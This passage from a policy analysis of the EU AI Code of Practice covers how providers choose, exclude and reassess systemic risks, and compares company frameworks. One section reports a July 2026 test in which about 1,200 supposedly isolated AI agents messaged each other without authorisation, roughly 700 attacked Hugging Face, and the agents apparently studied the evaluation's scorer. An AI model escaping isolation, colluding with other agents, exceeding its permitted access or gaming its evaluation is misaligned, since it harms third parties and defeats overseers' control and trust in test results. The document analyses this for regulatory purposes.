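The November version is also meant to comply with SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues for this kind of shared documentation, which regulators in several jurisdictions could understand and accept. It would save providers from writing a separate file for each regulator, but it can also mix up the tests in different laws. One of METR's criteria, taken from the Californian law, is whether the conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed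 it. This criterion is a reasonable prompt for including a risk, but it would be a bad reason to exclude one under EU law, because many forms of discrimination or emotional dependence would not meet it.

METR warns that its example may not fully comply with the Code and does not consider it state of the art. Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art Framework, so by METR's own assessment, copying the example would not be enough.

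### A form for one decision

A provider can use the form below as its internal record of one decision and copy the "Decision" entry into the Model Report. The example concerns an invented provider whose customers use its model to run automated sales agents. This provider applies the increase test.

| Field | What to enter | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate risk | The harm, who suffers it and how the model contributes; model version and date | Sales agents learn to keep prices high together, although nobody told them to, and shoppers pay more (economic security). Version 3, 5 October 2026 |
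| Sources consulted | What the provider searched and when, including searches that found nothing; any warning from the AI Office | Research on pricing algorithms; incident databases; interviews with two competition economists and 12 retailers, all in September 2026. No reported case with this model and no AI Office warning |
| Essential characteristics | A separate finding for each of the three | Specific to high-impact capabilities: no, on the increase test. Significant impact on the Union market: possible. Spread across the value chain: yes, through retailers' software |
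| Contributing characteristics | A finding for each of the six | Grows with capabilities: no sign so far. Grows with reach: yes. Rapid: yes. Cascading: no sign. Hard to reverse: no. Asymmetric: no |
| Evidence | Methods, results, uncertainty and steps against under-elicitation | Agents kept prices high in 18 of 1,000 simulated markets, against 21 of 1,000 with an older, weaker model. The difference is −0.3 percentage points (95% interval −1.5 to 0.9), within the 2-point limit the company set in advance. Testers used the version with the fewest safeguards and gave agents the same tools as retailers do |
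| Dissent | Who disagreed and why, and how the provider responded | One economist thought a simulated month too short for agents to learn to cooperate. The company repeated the test over a simulated year and got a similar result. The economist would still include the risk |
| Decision | Include or exclude, the main reason, and whether another reading of the law would change the result | Exclude, because the tests found no material increase over the weaker model. The risk might count as systemic on the wide reading of "specific to" |
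| Approver | Names, roles and dates; any referral to the board | The head of product and the chief risk officer approved the exclusion. The board's risk committee reviewed it because of the dissent |
| Conditions for reopening | Events the provider can observe, and who watches for them | Agents gain long-term memory or can message competitors' agents; more than 50 retailers use the model to set prices; a competition authority investigates a similar model. The chief risk officer's team checks every three months |

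## Relying on an earlier assessment and reopening a decision

A provider that releases several models a year does not have to repeat all of its work for each one. Measure 1.2 lets it reuse the parts of a model's earlier risk assessments that are still appropriate. Under Appendix 2, it may also do less work on a particular systemic risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model.

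Neither Appendix 2 nor Measure 1.2 lets a provider carry over a decision to exclude a risk. Appendix 2 applies to systemic risks, so it does not cover a candidate risk that the provider rejected. Measure 1.2 concerns earlier assessments of the same model. For a new model, the provider has to go through Measure 2.1 again, although it can use the old record as information about a similar model and may only need to check that the recorded reasons still hold.

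### What makes a reference model safe

Appendix 2.1, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets three conditions for a "safe reference model":

- The model came onto the market before the Code's publication, or it completed the full risk assessment, its provider found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office received its Model Report.
- The provider making the comparison knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safety mitigations.
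- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's systemic risks are unacceptable.

Under the first condition, a model from before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody has assessed it under the Code. The Chairs who drafted the chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at that time. A flagship model from late 2026 would probably be too capable to pass a comparison with any of them, so this exception mainly helps smaller and cheaper models.

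The Code assumes that providers know enough about their own models. It assumes the same about another company's model if the provider has all the information it would need to do the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters. A provider with less information can still use the other company's model, but it has to justify why it knows enough and allow for the gaps with a wider safety margin. This would often apply to a downloadable model whose developer has not published the training data or internal test results.

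### Comparing the new model

The new model must then satisfy Appendix 2.2 separately for each risk. After identifying the new model's risks, the provider must not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for that risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities specific to that risk. The provider must not know of any difference in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, or have any other reasonable grounds to suspect such an increase.

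The glossary specifies that such comparisons refer to a single version of each model. A provider should therefore compare models under the same conditions, rather than compare a new model that has its safeguards on with an old one that has them off.

The benchmark condition makes the status hard to obtain for many risks outside the four specified ones. Public tests of cyber capability exist, but a provider would struggle to find a light-weight benchmark for a model's ability to make users emotionally dependent.

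Benchmarks also don't measure how many users a model has. In the earlier recruitment example, an equally biased model does more harm when more employers use it. The list of relevant differences in Appendix 2.2 does not mention the number of users, but a large increase could count among the "other reasonable grounds". A provider should check for such an increase whenever the harm grows with use.

### What the status removes

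| Duty | When the status removes it |
|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | For each risk with the status |
| Free access for external evaluators after release (Measure 3.5) | For each risk with the status |
| Updated Model Report every six months (Measure 7.6) | Only if the model has the status for every identified systemic risk |
| Published summary of the Model Report (Measure 10.2) | Unclear if the model has the status for only some risks |
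| Published summary of the Framework (Measure 10.2) | Only if all of the provider's models have the status |

Appendix 2 grants the status separately for each risk, so a provider that has it only for cyber offence should not rely on it to withhold a summary of the other risks.

The provider still has to identify the model's systemic risks, develop scenarios, run its own evaluations, decide whether the risks are acceptable and report serious incidents. It must also give the AI Office a Model Report that explains how both models meet the conditions of Appendix 2 (Measure 7.3(1)(h)). That explanation deserves close reading because the status exempts the provider from the external evaluation that might have shown the comparison to be wrong.

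### How small increases could add up

Suppose a provider tests cyber capability with 400 tasks, and its fully assessed model solves 40% of them. If the results are independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two such models is about 7 percentage points. A successor that solves 43% is within that margin. If the provider uses each successor as the reference model for the next, and each gains 3 points, the fifth successor solves 55%. That is 15 points above the fully assessed model, more than twice the margin of error, even though every step was within it.

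Appendix 2 allows a higher score only within a "negligible" margin of error, and 7 points is hardly negligible. The provider would need roughly 18,000 tasks to reduce the margin to 1 point. Appendix 2.2 also lets providers disregard "minor increases" in capability, but only if those increases do not materially increase the risk. If measurement error or missing information makes the comparison uncertain, the provider must add a sufficiently wide safety margin.

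These safeguards apply to one comparison at a time, so a provider that moves in small steps might still satisfy them each time. The best protection is in Appendix 2.1, which requires a newer reference model to have completed "the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". A successor that skipped external evaluation because of its status arguably has not completed that process. Appendix 2.2 supports this reading, since a provider whose model loses the status may have to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, which implies that the process was incomplete before.

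It is safer for a provider to compare each new model with the last one that went through the whole assessment process, and to record the total change since then, than to rely on a chain in which each model is compared only with the one before it. The Code does not expressly ban such chains, and a provider could argue that a model has completed the process if the provider did everything the Code required for that model. But that reading would let a provider go through many generations of models without an external evaluation.

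### Marginal-risk clauses

Some company frameworks contain a different kind of comparison, a "marginal-risk" clause. It lets a company proceed with weaker safeguards than it would otherwise require if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model with poor safeguards, because a second such model may add little to the harm that people can already do. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* criticises such a clause in an older version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

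The AI Office discussed these clauses with companies on 17 July 2026, at the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce. According to the European Commission, signatories set up the Taskforce to help them apply the Code coherently, and the AI Office chairs it. Maiziere (2026), in *Dispatch from Brussels*, a newsletter of the British trade association techUK, gives the fullest account of what the AI Office said. By this account, a provider could rely on such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate evidentiary and procedural safeguards. Maiziere advises companies to read this qualification carefully, because it makes the clause much narrower than some descriptions suggest.

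The published accounts differ on what the clauses permit. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a provider advancing its model's capabilities in response to a competitor, while CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a provider changing its safety approach. A provider could do one without the other, so its Framework should state exactly what the clause allows.

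The German trade publication Digital Magazin (2026), which dates the AI Office's report of the meeting to 3 August, adds that providers must document which competing model they use for comparison and which checks they will still carry out. Neither Maiziere nor CADE mentions these requirements, so they may be the publication's own interpretation, but documenting both would be a sensible minimum.

The Code gives these clauses little support. Under Measure 4.2, a provider may proceed only if the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and a competitor's carelessness does not reduce those risks. The best counterargument is that Measure 4.1 lets providers set their own acceptance criteria, which could take into account what attackers can already do with other tools. That may be reasonable for a model that adds nothing to those capabilities, but if every provider reasoned this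 way, each could use the others' unsafe models to justify its own.

Under Appendix 2, a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer by comparison with a model whose risks are acceptable. A marginal-risk clause instead relies on a model whose risks are unacceptable, so that model could never be a safe reference model. The clause also does not affect which risks are systemic. At most, it could affect the later decision on safeguards.

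A provider that still wants to use one would need evidence that the competing model poses the same danger in practice and that the people who would misuse it can obtain it. The provider's board committee should approve the decision, which should expire if the competitor withdraws its model or improves its safeguards. The expiry condition would also belong in the Model Report, under Measure 7.2.

### When the provider must look again

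| Event | What the provider must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds (Measure 7.6) | New full assessment and updated Model Report | A "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds |
| A deliberate change to the model that gives rise to such grounds (Measure 7.6) | The same | Before users get the changed model |
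| Six months since the last report on one of the provider's most capable models (Measure 7.6) | The same | At least every six months |
| Twelve months since the model's release, or earlier doubts about the Framework (Measure 1.3) | Framework assessment, and an update if appropriate | Every 12 months or sooner; updates without undue delay |
| A reference model loses its status (Appendix 2.2) | Find another reference model or complete the skipped work | Six months |

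The provider must give the AI Office access to an updated Model Report or Framework within five business days of confirming it. The provider can deliver a Model Report update up to 15 business days late on the same terms as an original report.

New evidence against excluding a risk can require an update under Measure 7.6, even though the grounds in that measure concern the case for accepting a model's risks. A provider that wrongly excluded a systemic risk never showed that the risk was acceptable. The measure also lists developments suggesting that the "systemic risk assessment", which includes identifying risks, was materially inaccurate.

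Under Measure 1.2, the six-monthly update requires a new full assessment even if nothing has gone wrong. The assessment begins with identifying risks, so the provider has to review its earlier decisions to exclude risks. It can reuse its earlier reasoning after checking that it is still appropriate.

A provider can skip the six-monthly update in three cases: the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, a more capable model will come onto the market within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. The first exception could lead a provider to overlook growing use, because it may not have to make a routine update when an unchanged model gains millions of users. A material change in use is, however, a separate ground for an update under Measure 7.6. According to Maiziere, the AI Office told the July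 meeting that evidence of actual use complements testing before release and informs several stages of risk assessment. A provider that collects such evidence is more likely to notice in time that use has changed materially.

The yearly Framework assessment examines the provider's general method. It covers whether the Framework suits the models the provider expects to have over the next 12 months, and whether the provider has followed it. If new evidence keeps overturning exclusions, the provider should correct the individual records and also question how it chooses risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies whose safety policies already include rules for updating those policies, so few large providers will find this duty entirely new.

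Other duties can fall due during the six months after a reference model loses its status. If an incident shows that the reference model is dangerous, it probably also casts doubt on the models that resemble it. The provider then needs to update the Model Reports for those models within a reasonable time, which could be much shorter than six months.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 11–13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more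 than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI has signed the Code, and the incident gave it at least two grounds for an update under Measure 7.6. First, the measure lists serious incidents and near misses involving "the model or a similar model", so even if the agents ran on an unreleased model, OpenAI would still have to reconsider any released model with materially similar capabilities. Second, the incident casts doubt on the external validity of earlier evaluations, particularly if they tested agents one at a time. A change in use is a weaker ground, because the attack happened in OpenAI's own test and not in a customer's product.

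Measure 1.3 sets a somewhat stricter condition for an early Framework assessment, since the incident must be likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable. There is a good case that this incident meets it. If OpenAI's Framework relied on isolation to contain agents during tests, the assessment should also record why the isolation failed and how the company will prevent another failure.

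Measure 9.3 sets a separate and much shorter deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. A provider must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved, which would be 25 July if counted from 20 July. If a reference model had also lost its status on 20 July, the provider would have until 20 January 2027 to deal with the models that depended on it.

Loss of control and cyber offence are both specified risks, so the incident does not change whether they are systemic. It changes the scenarios, the evidence and possibly the conclusion that the risks are acceptable. If the earlier record had considered only single agents, a revised entry might read:

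> *Loss of control, revised after the July 2026 incident.* In the previous assessment, the provider assumed that test environments would isolate agents from each other and from the internet. In the incident, about 1,200 agents communicated without authorisation, and about 700 joined an attack on another company. The provider traced the attack to its agents a week after it ended. It therefore no longer considers isolation sufficient protection. It has added a scenario in which agents coordinate against instructions, and will test how quickly staff can detect and stop a large group. Until those tests succeed, the provider will not run comparable groups of agents with access to outside systems.

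The entry should not claim more than the evidence supports. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it identified them, so the incident is stronger evidence of a failure to direct and monitor them than of an inability to shut them down. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This suggests misalignment with the testers' intentions but is weaker evidence of a general drive for power.

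For cyber offence, the record would have to include a successful attack on a real company, which is more informative than a high score in a simulation. Hundreds of agents attacking together show how an attack could grow, although a provider might argue that an attack on one target is not "large-scale", as the Code's definition requires. The new scenarios should cover both agents that attack without human instruction and a criminal who deliberately directs a similar group. The provider should also state which safeguards were active during the test, because the released model might behave differently with more safeguards.

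If the model has now reached the highest risk tier in the Framework, the provider needs to add another tier, since Measure 4.1 requires at least one that the model has not reached. The provider should also treat the scores from the compromised evaluation with caution. Agents that were studying the scorer may have scores that do not reflect their real ability, which would make those scores a poor basis for a comparison under Appendix 2.2.

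Other providers with similar models have the same reason to review their records. They should also reconsider any risk they excluded on the assumption that agents could not communicate. In the earlier example of automated sales agents, the provider planned to reopen its decision if the agents became able to message competitors' agents. After July 2026, it would need to test whether its agents could find a way to do this on their own.

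## What providers have published about their choices

Outsiders cannot read most of the records described so far. Providers give their full Frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office. They usually publish a framework or a summary of one, "system cards" about individual models, and general statements. These documents show fairly clearly which risks a company takes most seriously, but they contain very few reasons for leaving a risk out.

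### Who has signed the Code

The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other 15 are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. The Commission mentions xAI separately because xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list.

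The list does not show which companies other than xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission says in its FAQ that this chapter is optional for providers that neither develop nor plan to develop a model with systemic risk, so some of the smaller companies may have signed only the other two. OpenAI relies on the chapter, since it has published a summary of its Framework under it. Anthropic and Google would have little reason to sign the Code without this chapter, but the list alone does not prove that they signed it.

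The list has also become shorter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025, and the Commission's page does not explain the difference. Citations of the list should therefore include the access date.

xAI announced its partial signature on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). Outlook Business (2025) reported that the company considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. It has to show by other means that it meets its legal duties in those two areas, but for the choice of systemic risks it is in the same position as any other Signatory.

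Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code appeared, that it would not sign (UGGC Avocats, *AI Act*, 2025). It cited legal uncertainties (PPC Land, *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*). Meta must still assess systemic risks, and the law firm UGGC Avocats adds that the Commission has announced stricter controls for companies that do not sign.

### What an omission can mean

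A company's framework may leave out a risk with no sign that anyone considered it. In other cases, the company may cover the risk in another policy, such as its rules for users, or may have considered the risk and decided to exclude it, ideally giving a reason.

Only a reasoned rejection of a risk resembles the decision that Measure 2.1 calls for. A separate policy may protect people well, but it does not establish whether the risk is systemic. If the published text omits the risk, the company may still have analysed it in a Model Report, so an outsider cannot conclude that the company broke the Code.

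System cards provide only limited evidence of how providers choose systemic risks. A card that reports a test for racial bias shows that the company ran the test, but not whether it used the result to decide if discrimination is a systemic risk, or whether it made that decision at all. METR's example framework includes a promise to give reasons in model cards, which would supply this information. OpenAI makes no such promise in its EU summary.

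In the opinion article *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the problem goes beyond the choice of risks. Companies also decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and she writes that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. That claim is somewhat too strong for Signatories, who must keep track of key decisions under Measure 10.1 and supply them if the AI Office asks, but it accurately describes what the public can see. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

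### The frameworks compared

The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared Measures 2.1 and 2.2 with the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published by autumn 2025. It found no public frameworks from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

Two of the five companies have since published documents meant for regulators. OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. The document serves as both its public summary under the Code and its framework under California's SB 53 law. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 for SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements", and described the framework's contents again in July 2026.

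The table uses these newer accounts for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the institute's comparison for the other three. Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI have no row because the institute did not include them.

| Company and document | The four specified risks | Other risks | How it identifies risks | Reasons for leaving a risk out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | All four, but no tiers for harmful manipulation | None named | Broad assessment using internal research, outside experts and official guidance | None for risks outside the four |
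| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (as described in July 2026) | All four | Discrimination, child safety and election integrity, studied separately | General methods, such as threat modelling and talks with experts | None in the July 2026 account; one for persuasion in an older policy |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation; loss of control partly, through automated AI research and exploratory work on misalignment | Promises to keep looking for other severe risks | Credits "early research", without a formal method | None reported |
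| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber and loss of control; deception of users, but no category for harmful manipulation | None reported | No formal process | None reported |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025; not a signatory) | Chemical and biological weapons and cyber as most urgent; the other two not reported | New catastrophic outcomes, if experts find any | Works backwards from catastrophic outcomes | General conditions that every risk must meet |

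The rows for Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta describe the situation in 2025 and may be out of date. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), all five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

No company in the table names a systemic risk beyond the Code's four. (Google DeepMind treats automated AI research as a separate area, but the Code's definition of loss of control already includes models that create or improve other models.) Every provider may have searched all five types of risk and found nothing else that met the legal definition, or they may have started from a short list of catastrophes and never looked much further. The published documents do not show which happened, but the second explanation seems more likely for the 2025 frameworks, which mostly predate the Code or concern catastrophic risk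 by design.

Meta, the one company that refused to sign the Code, describes its method of identifying risks more clearly than most providers do. It defines catastrophic outcomes, traces how they could come about, and then looks for threat scenarios that would be sufficient to cause them. It also holds workshops with experts to find outcomes it has missed, and designs new assessments if the experts find any. Google DeepMind says its list is based on research that found the listed areas most likely to lead to severe harm.

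Meta's method would still miss many candidate risks that the Code expects a provider to examine. According to the institute, Meta models a risk only if it is "plausible, catastrophic, net new, and irreparable". "Net new" is close to the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. "Catastrophic" and "irreparable" are stricter than the law. Article 3(65) requires a significant impact, which can fall well short of catastrophe, and the Code treats irreversibility only as a contributing characteristic.

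### OpenAI's two accounts

OpenAI wrote the most detailed of these documents for the EU. Its definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which the institute summarises as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

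Even the lower figures are a poor measure of some harms. A model that leads hundreds of employers to reject qualified applicants may harm thousands of people without causing deaths, property damage or any single incident. OpenAI gives the figures only as examples of severe harm, so it could count such a case, but it gives no example of a harm to fundamental rights that would qualify. This may be partly because OpenAI uses one definition for both "catastrophic" risks under Californian law and "systemic" risks under the AI Act.

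OpenAI's description of its process has some clear strengths, but they concern risks already on its list. It treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound on what the model can do, which guards against under-elicitation. It has also sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. OpenAI promises to document why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, but makes no such promise about the risks it decided were not systemic.

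OpenAI gives reasons for narrowing one of the specified risks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. Its definition covers all four kinds of weapon, but the threats in its two higher tiers are biological and chemical. OpenAI explains that building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, fissile material and special equipment, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It will continue to research threat models for nuclear and radiological risks.

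METR leaves nuclear weapons out of the CBRN tier in its example framework because AI models could not overcome the difficulty of obtaining the materials. It also leaves out radiological weapons because it expects them to cause relatively few deaths. The argument about materials is strong, but the one about deaths is weaker because a contaminated city centre could do great harm to public safety even if few people died. Both arguments belong in the later analysis of how large the CBRN risk is.

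OpenAI words its exception to six-monthly Model Report updates more loosely than the Code does. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, while the Code also requires the model's propensities and affordances to be unchanged. A model that gained new tools could therefore qualify for OpenAI's exception but not for the Code's. However, OpenAI lists riskier use or integration as a separate ground for an update, which reduces the practical difference.

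OpenAI's second account came out on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (OpenAI, 2026) explains in general terms how the company's work supports the Code. It cites testing before release, system cards, outside testers and the company's two frameworks. Its main example is cybersecurity, where OpenAI tries to limit misuse while giving trusted defenders access to its cyber capabilities.

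The article does not go through the Code measure by measure or discuss why any risk is missing from the list of four. Appendix 1.1 gives false content as an example of a possible systemic risk, and OpenAI describes watermarks and attached records of origin that help people recognise AI-generated media. However, it presents these as support for a different code of practice, on the transparency of AI-generated content. The article leaves unclear whether OpenAI also considered false content as a systemic risk, beyond the part that harmful manipulation covers.

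### Harmful manipulation

A company's reasons can change once a risk becomes mandatory, as with harmful manipulation. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left them out of its commitments. It did so because it had concluded, after consulting experts, that this capability was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in the current commitments" (quoted by the Future of Life Institute).

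This is the clearest published example of a company considering a risk and rejecting it. Anthropic named the risk, said whom it had consulted and gave its main reason. The policy was voluntary and the final Code did not yet exist, so the company broke no rule. But the same reason would be a weak one for excluding a risk under the Code, because the precautionary principle in recital (g) supports including potentially serious risks that are poorly understood.

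Anthropic's position later changed, though the published accounts do not show exactly when. A December 2025 post about its compliance framework listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic's description of the same framework also included harmful manipulation, so the list covered all of the Code's specified risks. Either the company added manipulation between those dates, or the December post, which was mainly about the Californian law, left it out.

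OpenAI includes harmful manipulation by name but sets out no tiers for it. It sets out three tiers for each of the other three risks (cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control), and estimates the probability and severity of harm only for those three. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory due to its nascency as a systemic risk area".

OpenAI's other reason is that safeguards around the whole system, such as monitoring after release, may suit these risks better than testing the model beforehand. This argument has some merit, because a persuasive article looks much the same whether a student or a propaganda agency requested it. A coordinated campaign may be visible only in the pattern of activity across many accounts over several weeks, which a laboratory test of persuasion would not reveal.

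This argument is about how to reduce the risk, but the Code also requires the provider to assess it. Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment before release, while monitoring begins only after release. Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers for every specified risk. Monitoring would also do little about another kind of manipulation in the Code's definition, where a model influences a few people who make high-stakes decisions. OpenAI's definition mentions influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, but not this narrower targeting.

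In September 2025, Google DeepMind had already included harmful manipulation among the areas for which it sets capability thresholds. This makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the risk is too new to be divided into tiers, although a published threshold may not be measurable.

OpenAI's document is a summary. The full Framework may contain more, but that seems unlikely because OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of developing an assessment method. The AI Office can check because it has the unredacted version.

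### Discrimination

Discrimination is not one of the four specified risks, and companies have published far less about why they leave it out. Anthropic handles it separately from the catastrophic risks in its two frameworks. After describing those risks in its July 2026 account, Anthropic adds that it studies other areas, including "societal impacts like representation and discrimination". It also mentions research on discriminatory outputs and on the emotional effects of AI.

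Anthropic's account suggests that the company takes discrimination seriously, but does not show that it has decided whether discrimination is a systemic risk. Having a research team is not a reason under the Code to exclude the risk. Valid reasons would be that weaker models discriminate just as much, that the impact is too small, or that the harm would not spread across the value chain, but Anthropic does not say whether it believes any of these.

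OpenAI does not mention discrimination in its Frontier Governance Framework or its July 2026 article. It may have examined the risk for a Model Report, but the public cannot tell whether it did.

Meta's general conditions at least suggest a reason why its framework leaves out discrimination, an omission that civil-society groups complained about in 2025. Most cases of discrimination would not count as catastrophic, and a company might regard a rejected job application as reparable. For the reasons given above, this would not justify the omission under EU law.

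Anthropic and OpenAI have both explained why they treated manipulation cautiously, perhaps because experts and regulators had already listed it as a risk. Neither has published a comparable explanation for discrimination, although the Code gives providers much more freedom to exclude it and therefore more reason to explain their choice.

A short public statement would be enough to remove the doubt. An invented company might write:

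> *The company considered discrimination as a candidate systemic risk and excluded it.* In recruitment and lending tests, the model was no more biased than a much weaker one, within a limit set in advance. The company found no sign that the model's new capabilities had led employers or banks to use it more widely. It continues to test for bias under its usage policy, and will reconsider the decision if customers start to automate whole selection processes.

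The statement presents the decision separately from the policy, so a reader can disagree with the evidence without guessing what the company decided. It also contains nothing that would help an attacker.

### Studies that score the frameworks

Several independent studies have graded company frameworks or compared them with the Code, but the grades measure general safety practice, not compliance with the Code.

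The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), carried out at SaferAI. They assessed the frameworks that 12 companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and cover risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. For each company and criterion, the researchers recorded a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning.

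Anthropic had the highest overall score (34%) and Cohere the lowest (8%). The median was 18% overall and 16% for risk identification. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 47% for risk identification.

Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrated on fixed categories such as CBRN and cyber offence. Such a framework would give the AI Office little reason to believe that the provider had searched properly for systemic risks beyond the four the Code lists.

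The criteria include practices that the Code does not require, so a score of 16% does not mean that a company meets 16% of the Code. The researchers assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that a company's practice may differ from its documents. They finished their assessment before OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework.

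Their findings on governance matter for the approval of exclusions because they show that, in 2025, few companies had publicly described the kind of independent check that would catch a mistaken exclusion. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic described a similar position in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 mentioned a related role. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, the approach behind marginal-risk clauses.

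The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index grades nine companies' safety practices in six areas, with the help of an independent panel. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their numerical scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F.

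Whether a company signed the Code is a poor guide to its grade. Meta, which refused to sign, rose from sixth to fourth place, above xAI and Mistral. This suggests that outsiders can learn little from a signature without evidence of what the company did afterwards. It does not show that Meta chooses its systemic risks better, because the index covers much more than that choice.

In the institute's view, the newer frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who decides. The institute stopped collecting evidence for its index on 3 June 2026, six days after OpenAI published its framework and two months before enforcement began. The index therefore cannot show whether the Commission's powers have changed anything.

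Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) stayed closest to the Code. For *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, they searched public documents from more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety and security measure. The paper is useful for finding precedents, but a relevant passage does not prove compliance. The paper is also based on the March 2025 draft, in which providers still "selected" further risks, so a passage that fitted the draft might not satisfy the final Measure 2.1.

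Outsiders also have difficulty judging changes over time. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that without change logs it was hard to distinguish such weakening from legitimate corrections. OpenAI now promises to publish a log of material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, with the justification for each, within 30 days of an update. The public should therefore learn why if OpenAI adds a fifth risk or drops part of an existing one, but the company has not explained how it chose the original four.

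## The AI Office's powers and how a review proceeds

The AI Office no longer has to rely on what providers choose to put in their Frameworks and Model Reports. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand documents, test models, require changes and impose fines. It does not have to use every power or follow a fixed sequence, but a review of a provider's choice of risks would usually run in this order:

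| Stage | What can trigger it | What the AI Office can learn about an excluded risk | What protects the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report | A release or an update | Which risks the provider identified, and any rejected candidates it lists | Confidentiality |
| Informal dialogue | Any question about the report | Whatever the provider chooses to explain | It can decline to answer |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The need to assess compliance, or a request from the Scientific Panel | The full record of the decision, including test data and dissent | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
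| Evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a suspected systemic risk | How the model behaves in independent tests | The Commission must specify the access it needs, and the provider can object to the experts |
| Measures or commitments (Article 93) | For mitigations, serious concern after an evaluation | Further explanations during the dialogue | A hearing, and the chance to offer commitments |
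| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent infringement | The provider's written defence of its decision | Preliminary findings, access to the file and the EU courts |

### Reading the report and talking to the provider

The European Commission requires providers to submit their documents through EU SEND, a secure platform. The AI Office can study these documents without suspecting a breach. If a Model Report covers only the four specified risks, the AI Office has an obvious reason to ask what other risks the provider considered.

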